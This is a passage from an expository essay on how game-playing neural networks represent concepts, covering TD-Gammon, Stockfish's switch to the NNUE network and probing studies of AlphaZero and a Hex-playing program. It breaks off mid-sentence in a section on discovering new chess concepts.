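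In principle, he could have run such an experiment simply by holding the second unit at its average activation and letting the network play on. If the unit measured attacking chances, the network's estimates should have changed most in positions with White men on the bar and very little in pure races, and the network should have passed up some attacks. As with any intervention, a null result would have been weaker evidence than a clear effect.

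Frey mentioned both the discovery and the definition of features, and Tesauro's evidence is much weaker for definition than for discovery. The network learned quantities that improved its play, and two of them resemble concepts players know. But a person had to look at the weights and propose the definitions, and nobody tested whether they were right.

### Adding handwritten features again

When Tesauro gave a self-play network all of Neurogammon's features, its score against Gammontool rose from 66.2% to 73%, and it won nearly 60% of its games against Neurogammon. The new network also had 80 hidden units instead of 40 and more than 25,000 weights instead of roughly 8,000, and it trained on over 300,000 games instead of 200,000. Tesauro had found that larger networks and longer training both helped, so either could account for part of the gain. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain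 came from important information that the raw-board network had not learned. A comparison with a raw-board network of the same size and training would have shown how much the handwritten features added.

Every version of TD-Gammon from 1.0 onward used handwritten features. The program became famous for results such as a 40-game session in which version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Such results are strong evidence for self-play as a training method, but they don't show much about what a network can discover from the raw board.

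Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, questioned how much the learning rule had contributed. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, made small random changes to produce a challenger, and had the two play a few games. If the challenger did well enough, they moved the original weights slightly toward it. This crude hill-climbing used no temporal differences or derivatives, yet it produced a network that won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program Tesauro released. They concluded that the dice and constant changes of fortune in backgammon make self-play unusually effective.

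In a published reply, Tesauro pointed out that his 1992 networks did much better against the same benchmark. He suspected that the hill-climbing network had learned only an approximately linear function, despite its hidden units. If so, it played respectably without discovering any features beyond what a weighted sum of its inputs could express. That would make a program's strength, or the presence of a hidden layer, poor evidence that training has produced new concepts.

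### What players learned from TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon changed backgammon experts' minds, but they learned from its moves rather than its weights. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means placing a blot on a valuable location and hoping to cover it next turn. TD-Gammon rated separating the two men at the far end of the board more highly.

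In 1992, Robertie published an analysis comparing TD-Gammon's move with slotting, based on rollouts. In a rollout, a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the results. The rollouts favoured TD-Gammon's move, a few leading players tried it with success, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournaments. Players could test the move without knowing which hidden units had produced the recommendation. They had to find their own reasons for it, which need not match anything in the network.

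Other researchers soon tried temporal-difference learning on games without dice. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski trained networks to play Go and found that adding some randomness to the training was important. Tesauro described their results as encouraging, but he expected raw inputs to be a bigger obstacle in Go and chess than in backgammon. A blot is usually bad wherever it stands, so a backgammon network can learn a fair amount from each location separately. In chess, the value of a knight on a given square depends much more on the pieces around it, and a program that evaluated positions with a weighted sum of the raw board might play worse than a beginner.

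## Stockfish's change from handwritten terms to a neural network

Chess programs relied on handwritten features for much longer than backgammon programs did. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world, is free and developed by volunteers. It had only a handwritten evaluation function until 2020, when it switched to a small neural network. The old function stayed in the code for three more years, so anyone could compare the two functions on the same position.

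### The handwritten terms

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) lists 13 terms in the old function. Material adds up the values of the pieces, adjusted for where they stand, and Imbalance rewards combinations such as the bishop pair. Mobility counts the safe squares that pieces can move to, which improves on Shannon's count of all legal moves. Space measures how much of the center a side controls securely. Other terms cover king safety, threats, passed pawns and each type of piece except the king. The rook term, for example, rewards a rook on an open file. The last term, Winnable, shrinks the score in endgames that are hard to win.

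Experts wrote these terms, and the developers tuned them by playing large numbers of test games. A term could have two values, M for the middlegame and E for the endgame. The program blended them:

term = p·M + (1 − p)·E

The number p falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board, so it works like one of Berliner's application coefficients.

A user could type the command "eval" to print a table of every term. Here is a shortened version with invented numbers, in pawns, for a position where p is 0.75 and the other terms are zero:

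| Term (White minus Black) | Middlegame | Endgame | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.80 | −1.20 | −0.90 |
| Mobility | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.45 |
| King safety | +1.20 | 0.00 | +0.90 |
| Passed pawns | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Threats | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Total | +0.90 | −0.90 | +0.45 |

White is about a pawn down, but its attack on the black king is worth more than that. If exchanges lowered p to 0.25 and changed nothing else, the total would be −0.45, so White should avoid them.

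Each line of such a table combined many smaller rules. King safety, for example, took account of weak squares, the pawns sheltering the king and the enemy pieces that could attack it. Winnable also depended on the other terms. If the program halved a two-pawn lead because the endgame was likely to be drawn, Winnable contributed −1.

### Named inputs and unnamed hidden values

In 2018, Yu Nasu designed NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network", for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the project adopted it on 6 August 2020 and first released it in Stockfish 12. Pálsson and Björnsson put the immediate gain at 80 Elo points. Elo is a rating scale on which an 80-point lead predicts a score of about 61%.

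The first network learned to predict the scores from Stockfish's moderate-depth searches. As Maharaj and colleagues point out, those scores came from the handwritten function, so the old terms indirectly influenced the new evaluation. Training later moved away from those scores. Stockfish's release notes for version 18 mention over 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, an open-source successor to AlphaZero.

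Each input to the first network is 1 or 0 and pairs a king's square with the kind and square of another piece. For example, one input is 1 only if the black king is on g8 and the black queen is on d8. With 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and ten kinds of piece besides kings, there are 40,960 inputs for each king. About 30 of them are 1 at the start of a game.

The first hidden layer has 256 values for each king. Before the network applies its nonlinear function, these values are

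z = b + (sum of a(i) over all inputs i that equal 1)

Here a(i) is a list of 256 weights for input i, and b is a list of 256 constants. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program doesn't need to calculate the sum again:

z(new) = z(old) − a(king and knight on g1) + a(king and knight on f3)

Doing this for both kings takes 1,024 additions and subtractions, compared with about 15,000 for a fresh calculation with all the pieces on the board. If a king moves, every input that includes that king changes, so the program has to recalculate that king's half. The later layers are much smaller, with sizes of 32, 32 and 1 according to *Stockfish NNUE*, a page from a chess programming wiki.

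Almost all of the network's roughly 10 million weights therefore belong to inputs a person can name exactly. For example, one weight might set how much a white knight on f3 adds to hidden value 117 when the white king is on g1, although nobody assigned a meaning to that hidden value.

The networks grew in later versions. Stockfish 14's network had 45,056 inputs per side, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Sobczyk (2021, *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005*) halved the number of first-layer weights per hidden value by reflecting the board whenever the king stood on the left. The same build doubled the hidden layer to 1,024 values per side. Source code from a later version (Stockfish, *nnue architecture*) has a hidden layer of 3,072 values per side, which gives the first layer about 69 million weights. Layers of 15 and 32 values follow it. The current release, Stockfish 19, uses the sixteenth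 version of the architecture, which adds inputs for threats and pairs of pawns.

The program chooses among eight sets of later layers according to the number of pieces on the board, so a hidden value can have different effects at different stages of the game. The inputs also contribute directly to the output through an ordinary weighted sum that skips the hidden values. A person can read this sum much like the piece-and-square values that Beal and Smith displayed as diagrams.

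### The removal of the old function

The developers removed the handwritten function on 11 July 2023, the timestamp on *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023). They later announced the change to a fully neural evaluation in the release notes for version 16.1.

Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the developers' reasons for removing the handwritten evaluation. It made up roughly 25% of the code, but Stockfish by then used it only when a large material difference had nearly decided the position, where its speed outweighed its inaccuracy. The developers had kept it partly because they hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements, but they had not.

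They tested the removal in three matches of 100,000 games each. In the first, the version without the old function won 24,916 games, lost 25,592 and drew the rest, a loss of 2.35 Elo points. The other two matches showed losses of about 1.7. These small figures measure only the function's last remaining job. As a full replacement for the network, it was about 250 points weaker, according to the project's wiki, which Lichess' *SF wiki exploration* quotes. (The wiki dates the removal to August.)

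When a user on the forum TalkChess asked why the developers could not keep the old function as an option, syzygy (2023) replied in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* that it was a lot of code. Readability was not among the stated reasons for the change. In another TalkChess post, syzygy disputed that handwritten evaluations had ever produced human-like play. Players recognised the names of the terms, but a sum of those terms could still lead to moves that looked like a computer's.

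### What the engine can still report

Stockfish still gives a score and the line of play it expects, and it can convert the score into chances of a win, draw or loss. None of these outputs shows how much each feature of the position contributed to the score. The conversion uses a formula that Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, refitted to 3.1 million games. Since version 15.1, a score of +1 has meant a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent, instead of an advantage of one pawn.

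Stockfish 16 was the last release with both the handwritten evaluation function and the neural network. Its eval command still showed the handwritten terms, but the engine used the network to choose its moves in most positions, so a user who explained a move from those terms could easily have given the wrong reason. For the network, the command labelled the direct route's contribution "material" and the hidden layers' contribution "positional". These labels are loose, because the hidden layers can also respond to material.

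The command also estimated each piece's value by removing it from the board and evaluating the position again. This intervention on the input gives results that are easy to understand, but the piece values need not add up to the evaluation. In the earlier bishop example, two bishops are worth 6.5 and one is worth 3. Removing either bishop lowers the evaluation by 3.5, so the two values add up to 7, not 6.5.

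### Comparing the network with the old terms

Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a weighted sum of the 13 handwritten terms to the Stockfish 14.1 network's evaluations of 100,000 positions. They used Shapley values to divide the credit between overlapping terms. A term's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the fit's r² over every possible order of adding the terms. If term A alone gives an r² of 0.5, term B alone gives 0.4 and both together give 0.6, then A adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second. A's Shapley value is therefore 0.35, and B's is 0.25.

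Here are the shares for every term except the five that rate one type of piece each (pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens), with the same calculation for the handwritten function alongside:

| Term | Network | Handwritten function |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
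| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

With those five terms included, the handwritten column adds up to 1, as it should, and the network's column adds up to 0.75. Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full fit, so the terms should explain 75% of the variation in the network's evaluations, but Pálsson and Björnsson write that they explain less than half. On either figure, a weighted sum of the old terms leaves at least a quarter of the variation unexplained, and material and Winnable account for most of what it explains.

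King safety shows the largest relative drop, to less than a quarter of its share in the handwritten function. This could mean that king safety has little effect on the network's evaluation, or that the network measures it differently from the handwritten formula. To find out, Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two functions favoured opposite sides. The handwritten function often overestimated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king at once, while the network's estimates were more realistic. The network also evaluated forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote more accurately, even though the Threats term explained almost none of its evaluation.

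Pálsson and Björnsson concluded that the network had learned a better way to evaluate king safety. Their examples support the claim that it responds to real attacks, but they don't identify the quantity that replaced the old term. The researchers also picked out the common themes by eye from positions selected for strong disagreement, so the examples can't show how often the network's evaluation was correct.

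Pálsson and Björnsson fitted linear probes to the network's inputs and to its first hidden layer, and every concept scored higher in the hidden layer. The score for Winnable rose more than fourfold, while the score for Space hardly changed. They took the increases as evidence that the network was learning to represent the concepts. But part of the increase may have occurred because the hidden-layer probes were easier to fit, since each had about 2,000 weights, compared with about 45,000 for a probe on the inputs.

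King safety and threats generally had low probe scores too, but a later experiment by the same researchers suggests that this is weak evidence that the network lacks them. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. As training went on, a linear probe became worse at detecting from those numbers whether White had a queen. Yet the reconstructed board showed that the numbers still contained this information, and a probe with hidden layers tracked it much better.

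### Retraining the network without a concept

The 2024 paper also measured how much a concept mattered to Stockfish's strength. Pálsson and Björnsson trained the network of Stockfish 15.1 from scratch several times, each time leaving out every position in which a particular concept was true. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions:

| Positions left out of training | Loss in Elo points |
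|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 (±3.8) |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 21.7 (±3.6) |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 11.7 (±3.4) |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 10.0 (±3.8) |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colors | 6.7 (±3.3) |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 (±3.3) |

They designed the last concept to be irrelevant, and leaving it out had no clear effect. The changes in evaluation also mostly made sense. One network was trained without positions where only one side had a queen, and it valued a queen about half a pawn lower. Another was trained without bishop-pair positions, and it valued the second bishop less.

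The researchers then probed the second layer of each network, using a million positions from games on the website Lichess. The bishop pair and the knight pair had almost identical probe scores, although leaving out the bishop pair reduced playing strength twice as much. Across the six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's score and the loss in strength was 0.69.

The probe's score fell when the network was trained without examples of a concept, and the size of this fall was a better guide to the loss in strength. With a neural-network probe, the correlation between the two was 0.92. The score hardly fell for the less important concepts, so a probe could detect a concept in a network that had never trained on an example of it.

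Six concepts are too few to establish a correlation of 0.92 with much confidence. Leaving out positions also removes whatever else those positions have in common, and Pálsson and Björnsson warn that this could have harmed the networks in unintended ways. They also did not test king safety, the term whose role in the network is most puzzling. King safety would be hard to test by leaving out positions because it varies by degree and is present in nearly all of them.

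### Threats return as inputs

Stockfish's developers have since given the network some chess relationships directly. sscg13 (2025, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*) added inputs for pairs of pieces where one attacks the other's square. One input might be 1 when a white knight on f3 attacks a black pawn on e5. In one test, the new version was about 14 Elo points stronger.

The earlier network already responded to some threats, so the gain suggests either that its hidden values missed some useful information about them or that the new inputs let those values represent other things. People decided which threats deserved a bonus in the old Threats term, but for the new inputs they chose only the relationship, and training set the weights. *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (anematode, 2026) added a similar relationship for pawns that block each other.

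Some of the new inputs turned out to be unnecessary. sscg13 (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, removed those for attacks on a king, which saved 13 megabytes, and the new version passed tests that check for lost strength. No enemy piece can be attacking either king in the positions that the network evaluates, because Stockfish does not evaluate a position while the side to move is in check, and the rules don't allow a player to leave their own king under attack.

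The weights can also mislead someone inspecting them for chess knowledge. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260409-1953* (2026) records that the parts of the network for invalid inputs contained random numbers between −1 and 1, left over from training.

The hidden values can also change when the inputs stay the same. *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (tony, 2026) reports that switching to a faster training algorithm lowered the network's sparsity, the share of values equal to zero, from over 60% to about 50–52%, for unclear reasons. The new network evaluated positions better, but any label tested on the old hidden values would need testing again.

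## Testing AlphaZero for known chess concepts

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and had it play against itself, with no human games or handwritten chess features, and it became stronger than any human player. So if a researcher finds a concept such as king safety in its network, people can't have put it there. The same concept in the first Stockfish network may have come from people, because that network learned from scores that a handwritten function had produced.

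Researchers had already found recognisable concepts in other kinds of network, such as units in image classifiers that respond to snow. But those networks had trained on pictures or text that people made, and people had chosen the classifiers' categories. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, wanted to know whether such concepts also appear in a network trained without human data. TD-Gammon had also learned without human data, but Tesauro had interpreted only two of its hidden units, by looking at their weights. The AlphaZero study used probes to test for about 200 concepts.

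### The network's inputs and outputs

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The researchers studied the network without the search.

AlphaZero's input consists of 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. Twelve of them mark where each kind of piece stands, for the player to move and for the opponent. The rest repeat this for the seven previous positions or record repetitions, castling rights, the side to move and move counts.

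The next twenty layers each have 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board. The last layer leads to two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible move, and the value output, which is AlphaZero's evaluation function, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move. Training moves the policy toward the moves that ranked highest in the search and the value toward the actual result of the game, without rewarding play for being human-like.

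### A probe for every concept, layer and stage of training

The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation function still consisted of handwritten terms such as mobility and king safety. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins, open files and many facts about pawns. They calculated the concepts for positions from 100,000 human games and fitted most probes on 100,000 of these positions. They used another 30,000 positions as the test set.

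They used the linear probe described earlier, with a penalty on large weights. For a concept with a range of values, the fitting procedure minimises

average of (ĉ − c)² + λ · (|w1| + |w2| + ... + |b|)

Here c is the concept's true value, ĉ is the probe's prediction, the w's are its weights and b is its constant. The penalty λ was between 0.003 and 0.01 for these concepts. It pushes most weights to zero, so a probe can score well only if a few activations carry the information. Without a penalty, a probe with more than 16,000 weights could easily fit chance patterns in the training positions.

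The score for these concepts is r² on the test positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers balanced the two answers and used

score = 2 × (share correct) − 1

so guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 75% of the time scores 0.5.

McGrath and colleagues fitted a new probe for each concept at each layer and repeated this for copies of the network saved during a million training steps. They plotted the results for each concept as a surface, with the layer on one axis and the training step on the other. They call this a what-when-where plot because it shows what the probe can predict, when in training this becomes possible, and where in the network.

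Each plot contains two controls, the raw input (layer 0) and a network with random weights (step 0). As a third control, the researchers fitted probes to random numbers, and these probes scored zero everywhere.

### What the probes could predict

| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 training steps onward; very low early in training |
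| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Score rises through the whole network |
| Stockfish 8's threats and imbalance terms | Score peaks at an early layer, then drops sharply |
| One side's piece count | Easy to predict at every layer and stage, including the raw input |
| Difference between the two sides' piece counts | Predictable only after training, and better in later layers |
| Number of a side's pawns on the same colour of square as its only bishop | Low score even at its best |
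| Random numbers | Zero everywhere |

The scores for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, but according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the bishop pair appears most clearly very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

Scores for concepts such as check and queen capture rise over the early layers, which fits the network's design. Each layer combines data only from neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop on one side of the board needs several layers to reach a queen on the other.

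The drop in the threats and imbalance scores is harder to interpret. The network may use this information in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or it may keep it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. In either case, testing only the last layer would have missed the information.

Players care how many of their own pawns are on squares of their bishop's colour, because those pawns get in its way. The result for this number is also ambiguous, since AlphaZero may not calculate it or may spread it over many activations. A disproportionate share of the low-scoring concepts involved pawns. The researchers suspected that the penalty was partly responsible, because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece.

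The two results for piece counts show how strongly the penalty can affect a score. A weighted sum of the raw input gives the material difference exactly, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. But the probe needs a separate weight for each kind of piece on each square, and the absolute values of these weights add up to 2,656. With λ at 0.003, the penalty is about 8. If the two sides typically differ by about 2 points, always guessing the average would give a squared error of only about 4, so this poor prediction would have a lower total of error and penalty than the exact formula.

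One side's total needs half as many weights, with a penalty of about 4. This total falls from 39 at the start of a game to almost nothing in some endgames, so guessing the average might cost 100. Here the exact formula is worth its price. (The typical sizes are invented, and the calculation assumes that the researchers did not rescale the numbers.)

A higher score in a later layer therefore doesn't always mean that the network has computed something a weighted sum of the input could not express. The network may only have gathered the information into fewer activations. The most impressive result is the r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score. Material makes up much of that score, so gathering the material difference into a few activations could account for a good part of the improvement over the raw input. The same process can't explain the rising score for mate threats, because a weighted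 sum of piece locations can't determine whether a king has an escape.

### Learning from the probe's worst errors

The researchers also looked at the 0.05% of test positions (about 15 of 30,000) where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In 12 of them, the probe predicted a score too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

These positions were in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's search continues through exchanges before it evaluates, much as Shannon had proposed, so its evaluation function can ignore that a queen is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, and its network then has to allow for the capture. This difference between the programs probably caused the probe's error.

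The researchers tried this combination of concept, layer and training step first, so they did not select it for its neat result. The example shows that an imperfect score can have an informative cause, but the explanation covers only a few extreme errors. The rest of the missing r² could come from the penalty, from nonlinearly encoded information or from other disagreements about chess.

### Piece values in the value output

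A probe shows that activations carry information about a concept. To connect concepts with AlphaZero's evaluation, the researchers predicted the value output directly from the concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w1·c1 + w2·c2 + ... + b)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, the range of the value output. Suppose the weight is 0.2 for a pawn and 1.0 for a rook. An extra pawn then gives a predicted value of 0.20, and an extra rook gives 0.76. The rook's value is less than four times the pawn's because tanh flattens as it approaches 1, but the weights still show that a rook is worth five pawns.

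The first version used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The researchers divided each piece's weight by the pawn's weight and plotted the results over training. After about 128,000 steps, the piece values had converged toward the conventional ones. The published article averages three training runs and includes error bars.

The piece values estimated from AlphaZero are better evidence than Smith's experiment that piece values come from chess itself, because Smith's program could learn only five piece values, while AlphaZero could have evaluated positions in any way its network allowed. The evidence is that the estimates came out close to the values players use. Getting five numbers is not itself evidence, since the researchers chose to estimate five values and any evaluation that favours the side with more pieces would have produced them. The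 estimates are also averages over positions from human games, and they don't show that the network stores a value for each piece or adds such values up.

The second version used six of Stockfish's terms, each scaled by its typical variation to make the weights comparable. Material mattered early, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps, when many of the probe scores were also rising. Imbalance, which includes a bonus for the bishop pair, ended with a weight near zero.

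Probes found imbalance in early layers but not in the last one, so imbalance's near-zero weight could mean the value output does not use it directly. But Stockfish calculates imbalance from the same pieces as material, so the fit may have attributed the effect of imbalance to material, as could happen with Samuel's mobility features.

McGrath and colleagues report the weights from these two fits but not how well the formulas predicted AlphaZero's values, so the share of the evaluation that the concepts leave unexplained is unknown. The r² above 0.75 measures how well AlphaZero's activations predict Stockfish's score, so it can't be used to calculate that share. Pálsson and Björnsson's results for Stockfish's own network suggest that the unexplained share could be large, since a weighted sum of the handwritten terms left at least a quarter of the variation there unexplained.

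### Looking for patterns without a list of concepts

The researchers also decomposed the activations without specifying any concepts. Each square has 256 activations in a layer, none of them negative. Nonnegative matrix factorisation approximates each square's list of activations as a sum of a few shared patterns, called factors, with nonnegative weights. For example, if one factor is (2, 1, 0) and another is (0, 0, 3), the activations (4, 2, 6) are twice the first plus twice the second. A factor's weights on all 64 squares can then be drawn on the board.

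They chose 36 factors for each of the 20 layers, or 720 in all, and fitted them to 10,000 positions. Several factors in the early layers had simple descriptions:

- One in the first layer appeared to mark squares that a piece could reach diagonally, but only for moves of up to three squares toward the upper right.
- One in the third layer appeared to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square.
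- Another seemed to mark good moves for the player to move, such as the capture of an undefended queen.

Most of the factors in later layers remain unexplained. Thirty-six may have been the wrong number of factors, or the factors may represent something too complicated to recognise on a board. Interpreting the pictures also requires assuming that the activations assigned to a square describe that square and its surroundings, which the network's structure encourages but does not guarantee. The three descriptions fitted most of the randomly chosen positions the researchers displayed, but they warned against treating any interpretation as definitive without a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

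The researchers also used 1.4 million positions to measure which pieces tend to be on the board when a particular activation is high. The resulting pictures can mislead by including pieces that don't affect the activation. For one first-layer activation near the square e4, the picture showed a row of nearby pieces and also rooks on a1 and a8, although a first-layer activation there can't receive information from those corners. The rooks appeared because the nearby pattern occurs mainly in openings, when the rooks have not yet moved.

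### A concept can be present without being used

A probe can seem to find a chess concept in AlphaZero when the network represents only some other property that usually accompanies it. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out if the two also occur together there. Even if the network does represent the concept, its later layers may not use it.

The probes relate concepts to activations, and the fits relate concepts to AlphaZero's value output, but neither shows whether the output depends on those particular activations. Both analyses could give the same results if one group of activations recorded the material difference and a different group determined the value.

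An intervention could test the connection, but McGrath and colleagues didn't run one, and they explain why it is difficult to design. Suppose a queen is pinned, shielding its king from an attacking piece. A researcher who wants to make the queen impossible to capture can't just move it away, because this would put the king in check and change other concepts too. The researcher could instead change the activations that a probe uses to predict the capture, but this could produce a combination of activations that no real position would cause, and the later layers might then give meaningless results.

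Before Kramnik saw the probe results, he studied 100 games between each pair of successive versions of AlphaZero. The version at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000, and he thought the main difference was that it handled material better. He noticed that the version at 64,000 steps handled king safety better than the one at 32,000. Material and king safety gained weight in the value fit in roughly the same order. This makes it more likely that the concepts were related to AlphaZero's play, but it doesn't connect any probe's direction to a move.

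Networks with similar plots can also play differently. A second training run produced plots much like the first run's, but AlphaZero's preferred openings could change from run to run. In the Ruy Lopez opening, one run gave the Berlin defence a probability of 93% and another gave it 5.5%. Players consider the Berlin and the other main reply about equally good, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the networks evaluate the position differently. Still, a list of the concepts they share would not have predicted which move each network would choose.

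### Comparing probes with behaviour in Hex

Hex is a simpler game than chess for testing whether a program uses a concept. Two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Pieces never move or disappear, and the game can't end in a draw. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied a program trained by AlphaZero's method on a 9 by 9 board. The paper tested nine concepts with both probes and specially constructed games.

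The simplest concept is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and the pieces connect. Another concept is the dead cell, an empty cell that can't affect the result no matter who fills it, so a move there is wasted.

The control was to rearrange the cells of every board in the same way, fit the probes again, and subtract their accuracy from the accuracy on normal boards. A rearranged board contains all the original information, but the pieces of a bridge are no longer next to the right cells. If a hypothetical probe is right 95% of the time on normal boards and 70% on rearranged ones, only the 25-point difference counts as evidence for the concept. This control is stricter than random labels, which test whether a probe can memorise examples but not whether it can detect a concept without knowledge of the game's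 geometry.

In the behavioural test for a bridge, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the program loses unless it fills the other. The tests for the other helpful patterns were similar, with 100 boards for each concept. By the end of training, the program used all of these patterns to win, and the probes could detect them.

The results were weaker on both measures for cells that a player should leave empty. The probes scored lower, and the program still played useless moves in 25% of the tests. The program may have encoded which cells were dead and played there anyway, because training rewarded winning but not winning quickly, and a player who has already won loses nothing by filling a dead cell. In one position that the program was certain to win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

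The study partly answers the objection that a program may not use the concepts that probes detect. A concept that probes detect is more likely to matter if the program also needs it to win. But the program used search in these tests, and search can find the right reply even when the network doesn't represent a bridge. The program's test results began to improve before the probe scores did, and early in training the full program passed more tests than the policy network alone. Lovering and colleagues think that the search discovered the concepts first and that the network then learned them by imitating the search.

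Each test of a helpful pattern could also be described as stopping an opponent who was about to win. A single general rule might have been enough to pass many of these tests, although the success rates varied by concept.

A closer test would compare the two measures on the same boards. If the probe failed to detect a bridge on five boards and the program lost on those same five, the connection would be stronger than if the program lost on different boards. Lovering and colleagues did not make this comparison or change any activations, and they say their results don't establish a causal relationship.

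### Chess on smaller boards

Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained programs similar to AlphaZero but much smaller on 4-by-5 and 6-by-6 boards. They probed the programs for both board sizes for material advantage, check, a threat of mate and a threat to the opponent's queen. They used 500,000 positions for each concept, half of which contained it. The positions came from games between many versions of the programs, because no collection of human games exists for such boards.

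| Concept | 4 by 5 board | 6 by 6 board |
|---|---|---|
| Material advantage | Develops early in training | Detectable before training |
| Threat to the opponent's queen | Develops after about 30 rounds of training | Develops during training |
| Threat of mate | Develops after about 50 rounds | Detectable before training |
| Being in check | Weak throughout | Develops throughout training |

Probes for random labels scored about zero, but two concepts were detectable in the larger network before training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and to connections that carry the input forward unchanged. Without the untrained network as a control, readers could have mistaken the detection of these two concepts for evidence of learned chess knowledge.

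The result for check is the most surprising, because a player in check has very few legal moves. The probe could barely detect check in the program on the smaller board, yet the program drew almost all its games against itself. A full search showed that correct play leads to a draw, so the researchers concluded that the program had learned to play optimally. Two weak players can also draw, so this isn't proof, but the program evidently played well without a clear linear representation of check. The researchers think check was poorly represented most likely because the ratio of legal to illegal moves is much smaller on this board than on larger ones, but they did not test this.

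Hammersborg and Strümke also warn that both of their programs represent material advantage but, unlike a human player, may not connect it with winning.

### Replications and concepts that nobody wrote down

Outsiders can't repeat the original experiment exactly because DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's weights. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) applied the same probing method to Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), AlphaZero's open-source successor, using networks with AlphaZero's architecture, and reported comparable results. The original findings therefore probably didn't depend on something peculiar to DeepMind's training runs, though the probing method's limits apply to the replication too.

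Work from 2025 and 2026 generally accepts the main finding. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* calls AlphaZero an ideal independent test because it had no human data. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) lists the study among the early work on chess networks and cites later research on other tasks, such as the puzzle game Sokoban. In that research, researchers showed that the parts of a network they had identified affected its output. The AlphaZero probes still lack such evidence.

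Another weakness is that the original probes used only standard chess positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) criticises a later study of AlphaZero's concepts for the same limitation. In ordinary human games, many features occur together, such as castled kings and intact rows of pawns. A probe could rely on such a combination and fail in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

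Probes can test only for concepts that someone has already defined. The scores for most of the 209 concepts stopped rising by about the tenth layer, and McGrath and colleagues took this to mean that their list mainly described the first half of the network. The later layers might be choosing moves or calculating features that were not on the list. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* argues that studying the program through human concepts is a bias that limits what researchers can discover, and describes a search for concepts that chess players did not already have.

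## Extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that nobody had defined. They looked for directions that distinguished its preferred lines of play from those it rejected, then tested whether four of the world's best chess players could learn from positions that illustrated those directions. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

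### A concept as a direction

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with some task and includes nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a direction v in one layer of the network, which is a list with one weight for each activation. For a position with activations z, the number

v·z = v1·z1 + v2·z2 + ... + vm·zm

measures how strongly the concept is present. Apart from the missing constant, this is the formula for a linear probe, but here nobody knows in advance what v will measure.

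AlphaZero's search provides the examples. From each starting position it produces a preferred line of play and others that it explored less or rated lower. The researchers assume that there is a reason behind a plan, so that some quantity is higher all along the preferred line than along a rejected one. They look for it by solving

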